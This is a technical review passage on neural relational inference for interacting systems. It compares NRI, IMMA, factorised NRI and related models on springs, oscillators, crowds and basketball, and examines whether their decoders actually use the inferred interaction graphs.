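### What the model recovered

Besides springs, Kipf and colleagues used the Kuramoto model, in which oscillators pull each other's phases into or out of step. Each pair interacts with probability 0.5, and the data contain each oscillator's phase velocity, amplitude and fixed natural frequency. The table shows graph accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

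| Method | Springs, 5 objects | Springs, 10 objects | Oscillators, 5 objects | Oscillators, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between paths | 52.4 | 50.4 | 62.8 | 59.3 |
| NRI | 99.9 | 98.4 | 96.0 | 75.7 |
| Encoder trained on the true graph | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.1 |

On springs, NRI did almost as well as an encoder trained with the true edges as labels. Although it had trained only on systems with springs, it also recognized 98.4% of the missing edges in simulations where no particles interacted. With three kinds of pair (no spring, a weak one or a strong one) and three edge types, it reached 99.2% accuracy. The ten oscillators were much harder for NRI. An encoder trained on the true graphs reached 97.1%, so the movements contain the information, but NRI failed to extract it from the prediction loss alone. NRI's accuracy on charged particles was also well below that of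 the supervised encoder.

To measure how much the graph helps prediction, Kipf and colleagues compared NRI with three other models on systems of five objects. The first has the same kind of decoder but passes messages between all pairs without edge types. The second receives the true graph. The third is an LSTM that takes all the objects together as input and has no graph. The table gives the mean squared error after 1, 10 and 20 steps, in units of 10⁻⁶ for springs and 10⁻³ for oscillators.

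| Model | Springs, 1 | Springs, 10 | Springs, 20 | Oscillators, 1 | Oscillators, 10 | Oscillators, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no graph | 0.041 | 21.9 | 702 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 47.4 |
| Full graph | 16.6 | 1,640 | 6,310 | 21.5 | 51.9 | 89.6 |
| NRI | 0.031 | 3.3 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| True graph | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 21.9 |

After 20 steps, NRI's error was about 300 times smaller than the full-graph decoder's on springs, and 2.7 times smaller on oscillators. NRI's decoder sees only the current state, which doesn't reveal whether two particles have a spring between them. It must have got this information from the edges, so it was not degenerate. NRI was still less accurate than the decoder with the true graph, even on springs, where it identified 99.9% of the edges correctly. One reason may be that NRI trained on soft mixtures of edge types, while the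 other decoder always had a single definite type for each edge.

The LSTM has a memory, so it can infer the springs from earlier motion. Its one-step error on springs was nearly the same as NRI's. With Pervez's noise variance, and if the error is an average over the four numbers in each particle's state, the difference amounts to about 0.1 nats over a recording of five particles. Encoding the 20 edges would take 13.9 nats. The comparison is rough because both models trained on rollouts, but it shows that a graph adds little to one-step predictions when the decoder can remember the past. After 20 steps, the LSTM's error was 33 times NRI's.

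NRI's spring decoder has no memory, which is a safeguard against ignoring the graph, though Kipf and colleagues do not list it among their remedies. They left memory out because position and velocity determine what happens next if the graph is known. Without memory, the decoder's only record of what the particles did before is the graph. For people, whose next move depends on more than their current position, Kipf and colleagues added a recurrent unit. A recurrent decoder could learn from the true states which agents react to each other and so need the graph less. They gave this decoder the true states for most of the recording and used rollouts only for the last M steps, because jumping back to the true path every ten steps would produce artefacts.

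### What the successors kept

Webb and colleagues kept the ten-step rollouts and the separate networks, but found the opposite failure. On systems with several kinds of force, the encoder sometimes used the edges to store a compressed copy of the trajectories. The decoder then relied on z, but z no longer represented a graph, and the model could only reproduce recordings that the encoder had read. Graph accuracy was often no better than guessing. They fixed this by having the encoder read the first 50 steps and the decoder predict the next 50. A copy of the first 50 steps doesn't help with that prediction, but knowing the springs does, because they stay the same throughout.

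The factorised model also represents combinations of forces differently. If two particles can interact through three independent forces, NRI needs 2³ = 8 edge types, each with its own network. The factorised model has a separate graph for each force, so each network trains on every pair with its force instead of only on pairs with one particular combination. On a system with two forces, the share of pairs for which the model identified both forces correctly rose from 89.1% to 94.0%. With three forces, the share rose from 57.9% to 63.3%, a difference within the variation between runs.

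A simpler version drops the random sampling and the KL term. It computes each edge as a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the force's message by it, so two particles whose edges are all zero exchange nothing. With two forces, this version matched NRI, at 88.8%. Even without a KL term, the decoder could ignore the edges, and Webb and colleagues used rollouts here too.

Many later models let the graph change over time, which gives each edge fewer predictions in which to offset its KL penalty. An edge in a static graph can improve 48 predictions, but if the encoder outputs a new graph every four steps, each edge can improve only four. Xiao and colleagues tried this on springs that never changed. Accuracy was 99% with one graph for 40 steps, 88% with a new graph every 8 steps and 80% with one every 4. They attribute the drop to the extra uncertainty from the additional latent variables. When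 the springs did change every 4 steps, their model's accuracy was 74% if it inferred graphs at the same rate, and no better than guessing if it inferred them more slowly.

Dynamic NRI, which Graber and Schwing introduced in 2020, uses a learned prior to reduce the KL penalty on frequent graphs. According to *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2021), this prior predicts each new graph from the past states and the previous graphs, while the encoder also sees the future. If the prior already gives an edge a probability of 0.99, confirming it adds 0.01 nats to the KL term instead of 0.69. Even a small improvement in the prediction can therefore justify keeping an edge that persists.

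*EvolveGraph*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), forecasts traffic, pedestrians and athletes with the same basic decoder, which has one network per edge type and an optional "no edge" type. The decoder reads the true states during a warm-up period and then its own predictions. Training starts with one fixed graph per recording, then adds a recurrent unit that updates the graph every few steps. Unlike NRI's encoder, EvolveGraph's takes only the past as input. The decoder reads the same past and has a memory, so by the identity in the first section the graph can't give an ideal decoder any new information. Rollouts penalize ignoring the graph only when the decoder has no other source for the same information.

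In a rollout, early errors make later predictions less accurate, and the decoder may then train on states that no real agent would reach. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, therefore feed the decoder a random blend of the true and predicted positions. They do this to improve forecasts, but the blend also restores some of the context that a pure rollout leaves out. They also replace the numbered edge types with a yes-or-no edge and a vector that describes its effect, because it is hard to choose the right number of types in practice.

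The original design is still in use. *GraIP* (2026), a benchmark for recovering graphs from their effects, includes NRI and its dynamic version among its standard problems. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026) lists extensions for directed graphs, mixed kinds of interaction and priors on how many edges each node has. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) reconstructs the trajectories of unobserved agents and gives them to NRI along with those of the observed agents.

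*Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (Patel, Grujic and colleagues, 2026) applies NRI to vortices in blood flow. Its model has two edge types, "interaction" and "no interaction", with prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The KL weight rises during training, as it did in Bowman and colleagues' work on sentences. In simulations of a narrowed aorta, the rank correlation between the entropy of the inferred graph and the severity of the narrowing was 0.96 in absolute value. However, the encoder receives the severity as an input and multiplies its edge scores by a function of it, so the graph could follow the severity even if the decoder did not use the edges.

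## Crowds and basketball: embedding each agent separately

Unlike Kipf and colleagues' spring decoder, a decoder for people needs a memory, because it takes several seconds to see whether Ann is following Ben or just happens to be near him. But a decoder that remembers everyone's movements needs the latent graph less. *Interaction Modeling with Multiplex Attention* (Sun, Kauvar and colleagues, 2022) introduces a model, IMMA, that avoids this problem by embedding each agent's past separately, then letting agents exchange information only through messages weighted by the latent graph.

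### A graph with several layers

IMMA takes the last 24 positions of every agent and predicts the next 10. In basketball, that is ten seconds of play followed by four. Its encoder works like NRI's and outputs K numbers for each ordered pair. NRI applies a softmax across these K numbers, so the edge types of one pair compete with each other. IMMA treats them as scores in K separate graphs, called layers, and makes an agent's neighbours compete within each layer:

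zᵏⱼᵢ = exp(eᵏⱼᵢ) / Σₗ exp(eᵏₗᵢ)

Here eᵏⱼᵢ is the score in layer k for the influence of agent j on agent i, and l runs over every agent except i. If Ann's three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The paper's notation is ambiguous about whether the weights entering an agent or those leaving it add up to one. Sun and colleagues identify each agent's leader as the neighbour with the largest weight, which fits the first reading.

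IMMA's layers represent several influences acting at once, such as when someone at a party walks towards a friend while avoiding strangers. Like Webb and colleagues' factorised model, IMMA needs one layer per influence instead of one edge type per combination of influences. Unlike in IMMA, neighbours in the factorised model don't compete for weight.

The decoder first computes each agent's state from that agent's own past, xᵢ, and then runs the same three equations at every step:

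hᵢ = f_emb(xᵢ)

mᵢ = Σₖ Σⱼ zᵏⱼᵢ · fᵏ(hⱼ, hᵢ)

h′ᵢ = GRU(mᵢ, hᵢ)

change in position = f_out(h′ᵢ)

Each layer has its own message network fᵏ. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small recurrent network, combines the old state hᵢ with the incoming messages to produce a new state h′ᵢ, which replaces hᵢ at the next step. All ten steps use the same graph. The decoder never receives true future positions, so it is trained on full rollouts.

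Sun and colleagues derive their objective from the ELBO, in which the encoder would also receive the future. They drop the future from the encoder's input because it isn't available when the model makes a real forecast. They add that training can also omit the KL term if the form of the weights restricts the latent enough. IMMA, like EvolveGraph, infers its graph from the past alone, so the graph can't help an ideal decoder that receives every agent's past. IMMA's graph can matter only because its decoder doesn't receive the other agents' pasts directly.

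Sun and colleagues also train the layers one at a time. They first train a single-layer model, then freeze its weights and add a second encoder and message network for the next layer. To avoid disrupting training, they scale the new layer's messages by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over 500 epochs. They want the first layer to learn the most important influence and later layers to learn the rest. In the simulated crowd, the forecasts avoided collisions much better once the second layer was added. This procedure relies on the softmax across neighbours, which lets each layer have its own encoder. With edge types, each pair's probabilities must sum to one across types, so adding a type changes the probabilities of the existing ones.

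### Tracing what reaches Ann

Take two agents, j and i, and keep the graph fixed. Agent i's state hᵢ comes from xᵢ alone, so xⱼ can enter the next state h′ᵢ only through the messages fᵏ(hⱼ, hᵢ). By the chain rule,

∂h′ᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂h′ᵢ/∂mᵢ · Σₖ zᵏⱼᵢ · ∂fᵏ(hⱼ, hᵢ)/∂xⱼ

Each term of the sum has a weight as a factor. If zᵏⱼᵢ is zero in all layers, the derivative is zero, and agent i's next step does not depend on what agent j did.

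In *Amortized Causal Discovery*, Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020) proved the same result in terms of Granger causality for a decoder like NRI's with a fixed "no edge" type. If the encoder chooses "no edge" from i to j, series i does not Granger-cause the model's prediction of j. The theorem covers only the model's prediction, so i may still influence j in reality. For the graph to match the true Granger relations, they also need noiseless data, a flexible enough model and training that finds the global optimum.

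A small example shows how this works over several steps. Ann, Ben and Cara are walking at 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 metres per second, and each person's state is just their speed. There is one layer, the message is the sender's speed, and the update averages an agent's own speed with the weighted messages:

h′ᵢ = 0.5 · hᵢ + 0.5 · Σⱼ zⱼᵢ · hⱼ

Ann follows Ben, while Ben and Cara follow each other. Each puts a weight of 1 on the person they follow and 0 on the other person. The table gives the predicted speeds of Ann and Ben for two starting speeds of Cara.

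| Step | Ann, Cara at 2.0 | Ben, Cara at 2.0 | Ann, Cara at 1.0 | Ben, Cara at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

After one step, Ann's speed is 1.10 in both cases, because her weight on Cara is zero. After two steps it differs by 0.25, because Cara changed Ben's speed in the first step and Ben passed the change on in the second. Numbering the three in order, with z₃₁ as the weight from Cara to Ann, the two-step derivative is

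∂h″₁/∂x₃ = 0.25 · (2 · z₃₁ + z₂₁ · z₃₂)

The second term, for the route through Ben, disappears only if Ann stops following Ben or Ben stops following Cara. A missing edge therefore rules out only direct influence, and over a ten-step forecast, information can pass along any chain of up to ten edges. This is reasonable, since people do influence each other indirectly, but it means that a single weight doesn't measure total influence.

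Suppose an earlier layer of the network mixes the three agents' speeds before the graph is applied, so that each state is 0.8 times the agent's own speed plus 0.1 times each of the others'. Ann's state starts at 1.12 and Ben's at 1.26, and after one step Ann's is 1.19. If Cara had been walking at 1.0, Ann's would be 1.09. Cara's speed has changed Ann's forecast in a single step even though z₃₁ is zero. A trained network could mix far more thoroughly and copy Cara's whole past into Ann's state. Its decoder could then forecast Ann well with every edge removed.

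Two small qualifications apply to IMMA. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a weight can only approach zero. IMMA's embedding network also uses batch normalization, which during training rescales each value using the mean and spread over a batch of examples. A trace of Ben's data can therefore reach Ann's embedding during training, but not at test time, when fixed averages replace the batch's mean and spread.

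### What the separate embedding leaves open

Embedding each agent separately, with weights that add up to one, rules out one kind of latent bypass, in which the decoder ignores z but still uses other agents' pasts. Suppose Ann's forecast were the same for every possible set of weights. Putting all the weight on Ben would then have the same effect as putting it all on Cara, whatever either of them had done, so the part of the message that affects the forecast could not depend on the sender. The decoder would have to forecast Ann from her own past alone. NRI with two learned edge types has no such guarantee, because both message networks can learn the same function.

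The argument holds only if an agent has at least two neighbours. If Ann and Ben are alone in the square, each has one neighbour, so the softmax always gives that neighbour a weight of 1, and the graph is the same whether they are a couple or strangers.

How much the decoder loses by ignoring the graph depends on how well people's own pasts predict them. For the best possible decoders that forecast each agent separately, the average loss in log-likelihood is

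Σᵢ I(yᵢ; x₋ᵢ | xᵢ)

where x₋ᵢ stands for the pasts of everyone except i. This is the conditional mutual information from the first section, with the others' pasts in place of z. For someone crossing an empty part of the square in a straight line, it is close to zero. If the others' pasts reduce the error variance of Ann's position from 0.10 to 0.09 square metres, the gain is ½ ln(0.10/0.09), or about 0.05 nats per coordinate. The embedding makes the graph the only route between agents, but it can't make the agents need each other.

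The encoder can also leave the graph uninformative while still letting information pass between agents. If it weights all neighbours equally, every agent's data reach every other agent, and the message network can select what matters. That network takes both agents' states as input, so it can output zero for a distant pair and a large message for a close one. If the messages are wide enough, their average can preserve everything about the neighbours, and the best decoder with uniform weights is as good as the best decoder with the correct ones. The decoder still depends on z, in that changing the weights would change the forecast, but the encoder outputs the same graph for every input, which is a kind of collapse without bypass. Learned weights may still help a network of limited size, but the forecasting loss gives no other reason to prefer them.

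The weights also cannot represent an agent that no one influences. They add up to one in each layer, so such an agent still has to put its full weight somewhere, and only the message network can cancel the effect. The total is 1 whether an agent has one strong influence or four equally strong ones, so it doesn't show how many influences the agent has.

Finally, the weights are real numbers, so an encoder can use them to store information unrelated to relations. The derivation above kept the graph fixed, but the encoder computes each weight from everyone's trajectories. In a group of four, Cara's speed could shift Ann's weights between Ben and Dan while Ann's weight on Cara stays near zero. Cara's data would then reach Ann's forecast without an edge between them. For eleven agents, each row of weights has nine free numbers. IMMA's basketball model has five layers, so each agent receives 45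 free numbers from the encoder, almost as many as the 48 coordinates in one player's recorded past. In the five-agent crowd with two layers, each agent receives only six. Webb and colleagues saw an encoder use its edges to store a compressed copy of the trajectories. IMMA's encoder can't leak the future this way because it never sees the future, but it can pass on information about other agents' pasts through the weights.

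### How new the embedding was

*VAIN* (2017), an attention model for forecasting groups of agents, already encoded each agent's features separately. It gave each agent an attention vector aᵢ and computed the attention weights as a softmax over −‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖². All information between agents passed through these weights, which *VAIN* described as learning the graph.

NRI's recurrent decoder, which Kipf and colleagues used for people, also has one hidden state per agent. At each step it computes

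mᵢ = Σₖ Σⱼ zⱼᵢ,ₖ · fₖ(hⱼ, hᵢ)

h′ᵢ = GRU([mᵢ, xᵢ], hᵢ)

where xᵢ is the agent's current position. Ben's movements can reach Ann's state only through messages, and with a fixed "no edge" type, a missing edge removes all of them, as in IMMA. So the barrier between agents already existed. IMMA's embedding adds a summary of the agent's whole past, computed before any message arrives. That makes the first step better informed, and it also gives each agent more to extrapolate from without the graph.

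By contrast, an earlier design mixed agents on purpose. In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) predicted the actions of trained software agents in small grid games. Their Relational Forward Model (RFM) stacks three graph networks. The first passes messages between the raw inputs, the second is recurrent and keeps a memory, and the third passes messages again and outputs the predictions. They put a round of messages before the memory so the model could store relations between things as well as their current states.

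Their Coin Game shows why this helps. Two agents collect coins of three colours, two good and one bad. Each agent knows only one good colour and must infer the other by watching its partner. To predict such an agent, a model has to keep track of the colour of the coin its partner stepped on, which involves two objects, the partner and the coin. The partner's state can include that colour only if it has already received the coin's message, because the partner's own path doesn't contain it.

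RFM has no latent graph. Its designers connect every agent to every other agent and object, and the model learns what to send along these edges. It also has a global vector that pools all the agents' states and feeds into later updates, so information could pass between two agents even if a researcher cut every edge between them. Tacchetti and colleagues measured influence afterwards, by the length of the message vector. In a game where agents can cooperate to catch a stag, the length of the message from a stag or an apple predicted whether an agent would move towards it. But each sender's state already contains information from others before the final messages are sent, so a long message from one agent may partly describe another.

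Tacchetti and colleagues counted how many steps passed before any predicted action was wrong, and found that RFM beat NRI by a wide margin in the Coin Game and the stag game. They suggested that inferring one graph at the outset, as NRI does, doesn't suit relations that become clear over time. A version of RFM whose edges connected each object only to itself was among the worst models. Mixing the agents early therefore helps prediction, and embedding them separately gives up that benefit.

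Mixing can also happen in models designed to avoid it. *GRIN* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent two latents, one for its relations and one for its private intentions. The attention weights come from the first, and the second enters only the agent's own forecast. But the encoder runs a round of message passing over all agents before it computes either latent. Ann's "private" latent can therefore contain information about Ben, and setting his attention weight to zero wouldn't remove it. Each latent has only two numbers, which limits the leak. On basketball, replacing the intention latent by its mean raised the best-of-100 average displacement error (ADE) from 1.72 to 1.87, and replacing the relation latent by its mean raised it to 1.89. These tests show that randomness in both latents helps, but not which agent's data each latent contains.

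### Forecast errors

Sun and colleagues tested IMMA on three datasets. The first is a simulated crowd of five agents who start on a circle. Each walks towards a randomly assigned leader, while a standard collision-avoidance algorithm steers it around the others. The second comes from PHASE, a simulator in which two animated agents cooperate to push a ball to a landmark. It has only 836 recordings, compared with 100,000 for the crowd. The third has 300,000 stretches of NBA tracking data, each covering ten players and the ball.

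The table shows the average displacement error over the ten predicted steps, averaged over three training runs. The basketball errors are in metres.

| Model | Crowd | PHASE | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all paths together | 0.241 | 1.024 | 1.113 |
| Graph attention, then an LSTM | 0.306 | 1.545 | 0.978 |
| NRI | 0.217 | 0.986 | 0.946 |
| EvolveGraph | 0.160 | 0.848 | 0.896 |
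| RFM baseline | 0.156 | 0.892 | 0.839 |
| RFM baseline with a "no edge" type | 0.160 | 0.870 | 0.938 |
| Factorised NRI | 0.151 | 0.883 | 0.804 |
| IMMA, one layer | 0.164 | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| IMMA, all layers trained together | 0.148 | 0.883 | 0.833 |
| IMMA, trained layer by layer | 0.139 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

The "RFM baseline" differs from the model Tacchetti and colleagues built. Sun and colleagues describe it as a network much like NRI that infers a graph but trains on the forecasting error instead of the ELBO. Comparing it with NRI therefore shows how much the objective matters, but not whether mixing the agents first helps or harms. Replacing NRI's objective cut the crowd error by 28%, and the complete IMMA cut it by a further 11%. On basketball the two reductions were 11% and 8%.

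IMMA with layer-by-layer training had the lowest error on every dataset, but its advantage depends on having several layers. On the crowd dataset, the single-layer version had an error of 0.164, against 0.156 for the RFM baseline, a difference larger than the variation between runs. It was also slightly worse than RFM on basketball and slightly better on PHASE. This suggests that a separate embedding doesn't improve forecasts by itself, though using only one layer may have cancelled out its benefit.

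Sun and colleagues also write that IMMA without layer-by-layer training beat every baseline on the crowd and basketball data. This is wrong for basketball, where the factorised NRI had an error of 0.804 and this version of IMMA had 0.833. The factorised model's edges can all be close to zero, so it can handle agents that no other agent influences.

Giving the RFM baseline a "no edge" type, which sends no messages, barely changed its errors on the crowd and PHASE data but raised its basketball error from 0.839 to 0.938. Almost all players on a court react to each other, and this type leaves the model with one fewer message network for the forecast.

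### The ablation that leaves the embedding in place

Sun and colleagues compared four versions of IMMA on the crowd data to find out which parts matter. Each version has two graph layers and about the same number of parameters. The table also gives the final displacement error (FDE), the distance between the predicted and true positions at the last step. The last column measures how much information one layer gives about the other, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

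| Version | ADE | FDE | Overlap between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge types | 0.156 | 0.317 | 1.0 |
| Attention layers | 0.148 | 0.294 | 0.46 |
| Attention layers, with a loss that separates them | 0.197 | 0.386 | 0.042 |
| Attention layers, trained one at a time | 0.139 | 0.279 | 0.13 |

The overlap in the first row is complete because, with two edge types, the second layer is one minus the first. Adding a loss to separate the layers made them almost independent but increased the error by a third. Training one layer at a time achieved most of the separation and lowered the error.

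The experiment can't show what the separate embedding contributes, although the embedding is the part that is supposed to stop the decoder from ignoring the graph. No row is labelled as removing it. The first row is presumably the RFM baseline, since their results are identical down to the standard deviations. Sun and colleagues say the embedding is the only architectural difference between IMMA and the other graph models, which would mean that the RFM baseline lacks it. In that case, the second row changes both the embedding and the attention, and the improvement of 0.008 could come from either. If the baseline does have the embedding, then every row has it, and no comparison tests its effect.

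Separate embedding is meant to make the forecasts depend on the graph, so forecast error would be the wrong measure of whether it works. A decoder that receives every agent's past can do anything IMMA's decoder can, so removing the separation should leave the best achievable error the same or lower it. The right test would be to train two models that differ only in whether the embedding mixes the agents, then compare how much their forecasts change when someone edits the graph's weights.

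The clearest evidence for IMMA's design comes from Sun and colleagues' test of the trained models, without retraining, on crowds with twice as many agents. The ADE of the RFM baseline rose from 0.156 to 0.333, and that of the factorised NRI from 0.151 to 0.310. The single-layer IMMA rose from 0.164 to 0.211, and the complete model from 0.139 to 0.195. When the agents walked twice as fast, the single-layer version was slightly worse than the RFM baseline, at 0.213 against 0.205, as it was on the original crowds.

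The normalised weights are a likely reason for the difference between the two tests. With ten agents instead of five, each agent has nine neighbours instead of four. If a decoder sums a message from each neighbour, the total can more than double, giving the GRU inputs outside its training range. IMMA's weights always add up to one, so its total message stays at the same scale. Normalisation therefore makes the model less sensitive to crowd size, though it also prevents an agent from having no influences. The separate embedding may have helped too, but the experiment doesn't distinguish the two effects.

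### Later models

*Disentangled Neural Relational Inference for Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Dax, Li and colleagues, 2024) used IMMA as a baseline and found much less favourable results for it. Two of the paper's five researchers, Jiachen Li and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on IMMA. On basketball, IMMA's average error was 0.965 metres, taking the best of 20 sampled forecasts for each recording. A plain LSTM that processed all the agents together had an average error of 0.830 metres, although it could make only one forecast per recording. The final errors were nearly equal, at 2.922 metres for IMMA and 2.895 for the LSTM.

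On particles joined by springs, the difference was larger, with 0.176 for IMMA and 0.024 for the LSTM. Normalised weights suit this problem badly because the pull on a particle is the sum over its springs. A particle with four springs can feel a much stronger force than one with a single spring, but IMMA gives both the same total weight. Dax and colleagues didn't test IMMA without its embedding, and a baseline may receive less tuning than a team's own model. Still, the decoder that mixes the agents freely did better than the one that has to pass information through a graph.

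The model from Dax and colleagues keeps an on/off choice for each edge but adds a list of numbers, 32 per edge on basketball, to describe the interaction. Its average error was 0.547 metres, or 0.381 when part of each list had to stay constant over time. By the end of training, it had switched on every edge, while Dynamic NRI, which has only the on/off choice, kept about two thirds of them. Dax and colleagues conclude that every player matters to every forecast, but a model with 32 numbers per edge can express a weak interaction in those numbers, so it gains little by switching the edge off. The graph of who is connected to whom carries no information when every edge is on, although the forecasts may well rely on the latent as a whole.

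Chen and Wang infer a separate probability that each edge exists, so an agent can have no incoming edges. To keep the graph from becoming more complicated than the data require, they penalize its entropy, a measure of structural complexity. They penalize entropy rather than the number of edges because a simple graph can have many edges, and having fewer edges doesn't necessarily improve forecasts.

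The forecaster in *Direction-Aware Kinematics-Conditioned Graph Hypernetwork for Human Trajectory Prediction* (2026) opens edges based on the agents' movements. In basketball, its standard settings keep an average of 78.5 of the 110 possible directed edges between the ten players and the ball. For the best of 20 forecasts, its average error is 0.84 and its final error is 1.16. Raising the threshold for opening an edge until fewer than half of the edges remained increased these errors to 0.90 and 1.25. A designer who wants a short list of who influences whom therefore has to accept a worse forecast, and training on forecast error alone favors keeping more edges.

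Forecasters can also do well on basketball with no interaction graph. *SimpliHuMoN* (2026), a model for predicting human motion, has no dedicated interaction module. Given two seconds of play, it predicted the next four seconds more accurately than GroupNet and MID, two established models that represent interactions explicitly. The paper still names a lightweight interaction module as the most promising addition, mainly because of basketball.

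## Good forecasts from wrong or unneeded graphs

A forecaster can predict well with a partly wrong graph. In one of Kipf and colleagues' simulations, five particles carry positive or negative charges of equal size. Every pair interacts, and the latent edge specifies whether the two attract or repel. NRI got about 82% of the edges right (82.6% in the paper's text, 82.1% in its table), yet Kipf and colleagues describe its prediction error as on par with that of a decoder given the true graph. The table gives the mean squared error in units of 10⁻³.

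| Decoder | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph without edge types | 1.09 | 3.78 | 9.24 |
| NRI's inferred graph | 1.05 | 3.21 | 7.06 |
| True graph | 1.04 | 3.03 | 5.71 |

"On par" is accurate for the first two columns, where NRI's error was 1% and 6% higher than the true graph's, but at 20 steps it was 24% higher. The decoder in the first row can't distinguish attraction from repulsion, yet its one-step error was only 5% higher than with the true graph. One-step error is therefore almost useless for judging whether the graph is right.

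Kipf and colleagues' explanation is that distant particles barely affect each other. If the model gets the sign of a force wrong, the error in the force is twice the force. The force falls with the square of the distance, so the squared forecast error falls with the fourth power. A wrong label adds 1/81 as much squared error when the pair is three times as far apart, but both mistakes lower graph accuracy equally.

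In a more extreme case, *GraIP* replaced NRI's learned decoder with a simulator of the true forces, so only the encoder had to learn. On five charged particles, the error fell from 2.1 × 10⁻³ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, while graph accuracy fell from 84.8% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator caps very strong forces, which makes the gradients vanish, so the encoder learned almost nothing. On springs, the simulator cut the error a thousandfold, but graph accuracy was 99.8% with either decoder. The differences in error mostly come from how accurately each decoder computes motion.

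Kipf and colleagues tested NRI on 12,000 basketball recordings of the pick and roll, a play in which one attacker blocks a defender to free the player with the ball. Each four-second recording tracks the ball, the two attackers and their defenders. The encoder read the first 17 frames, and the model was tested on forecasting the last 8. NRI forecast better than an LSTM but only as well as a decoder that passes messages between all pairs of objects, so this accuracy did not require a learned graph.

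The edges did form a pattern, with one type mostly linking the ball and its handler to everyone else and the other mostly linking the remaining three players. Kipf and colleagues call this an important semantic structure, and it may be, but it did not improve the forecasts. When they fixed one type as "no edge", the model learned the full graph.

A graph that looks right can even make forecasts worse. For recordings of a walking person, Kipf and colleagues found that the body's skeleton, with each joint linked to its neighbours, was "quite suboptimal". One of the learned edge types mostly linked a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. Arms swing in rhythm, so the motion of one hand helps to predict the motion of the other, even though no bone connects them.

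### Same error, different leaders

In the simulated crowd of Sun and colleagues, each agent follows one leader, so a model's graph can be compared with the correct one. The table shows forecast error and graph accuracy for models trained on ordinary crowds and tested on crowds with half the space or double the walking speed. Guessing would give 25% graph accuracy, because each of the five agents has four possible leaders.

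| Model | Half the space, ADE | Half the space, graph accuracy | Double speed, ADE | Double speed, graph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised NRI | 0.151 | 34% | 0.206 | 33% |
| RFM baseline | 0.150 | 72% | 0.205 | 70% |
| IMMA, one layer | 0.158 | 81% | 0.213 | 78% |
| IMMA, all layers trained together | 0.139 | 78% | 0.197 | 76% |

The first two models had practically the same error, but one identified the leader about a third of the time and the other about 70%. The single-layer IMMA had the best graph of the four and the worst forecasts. With ten agents, the factorised NRI had a lower error than the RFM baseline but a much less accurate graph (20% against 51%, where guessing gives 11%).

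The half-space results need some caution because they appear to include figures copied by mistake. The paper's figures for plain NRI, including the spread between runs, and for the complete IMMA's graph accuracy are identical to those from the original crowds. The double-speed results don't repeat the original figures, and they show the same pattern as the half-space results.

Sun and colleagues measure graph accuracy as the share of agents whose largest weight falls on their true leader. The score ignores how large that weight is, so weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 count the same as 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

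The score also counts only following as an influence. The agents swerve to avoid each other, so a model that puts Ann's largest weight on someone she is about to bump into has found a real influence, but the score counts it as a miss. A model may also represent the leader in a form the score doesn't measure. For example, a decoder with one network per edge type could represent following by a low weight in the scored layer, and the largest weight would then point to the wrong person. The factorised NRI's 34% may therefore understate what its edges contain.

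Graph accuracy scores from different papers aren't comparable either. Kipf and colleagues score every ordered pair of nodes, and their two edge types are equally common, so guessing gives 50%. In a network where only a tenth of pairs interact, a model that returned an empty graph would be 90% accurate.

### Replacing the whole graph

Neither forecast error nor graph accuracy shows whether a trained decoder uses its graph. One can test this directly by replacing the inferred graph with another, keeping the model and recorded past fixed, and measuring how much the loss rises. What the test can detect depends on the replacement graph.

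A shuffled graph is one the encoder produced for a different recording, so it is unrelated to the past that the decoder sees. If the loss stays the same, either the decoder ignores the graph or the encoder outputs nearly the same graph every time. Comparing graphs across recordings shows which. A uniform graph keeps every connection between agents but gives all neighbours equal weight, so a rise in the loss shows that the differences between the weights matter. An empty graph removes all messages and shows whether the decoder uses the other agents at all.

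In NRI's basketball experiment with a fixed "no edge" type, the model switched on every edge. Shuffling the graphs would change nothing, since they are all the same. Removing all the edges would probably raise the loss, but it would raise the loss by the same amount for a decoder with a full graph and no latent variable.

The rise in loss measures how much this decoder relies on the graph, which can be far more than the graph is worth. Suppose Ben turns left or right at the fountain with equal probability, and the graph predicts the right direction 90% of the time. A good decoder then has an average loss of 0.33 nats, and a decoder that never sees the graph has 0.69. The graph is worth 0.37 nats. With a shuffled graph, the first decoder is confidently wrong half the time, and its loss is

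½ · (−ln 0.9) + ½ · (−ln 0.1) = 1.20 nats

Shuffling raises the loss by 0.88 nats, more than twice the graph's value. Measuring that value requires training a second decoder without the graph, as Kipf and colleagues did with their full-graph baseline. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues reported replacing the graph in a trained model.

*GraIP* shows why a random control matters in a different kind of task, where a model adds edges to a molecule's graph before predicting the molecule's properties. On one peptide benchmark, the error was 0.355 without extra edges, 0.251 with random ones and 0.248 to 0.252 with learned ones, so learning which edges to add gave no clear benefit. The choice of edges did matter on ZINC, a set of small molecules, where the error was 0.209 without extra edges, 0.190 with random ones and 0.148 to 0.160 with learned ones.

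### Editing one edge

Sun and colleagues took the inferred graph of a simulated crowd, gave one agent a new leader, and had the decoder forecast from the same past. With IMMA, the agent headed for the new leader and the forecasts for the other agents stayed intact. With the RFM baseline, the agent made unrealistic turns and the other forecasts got worse.
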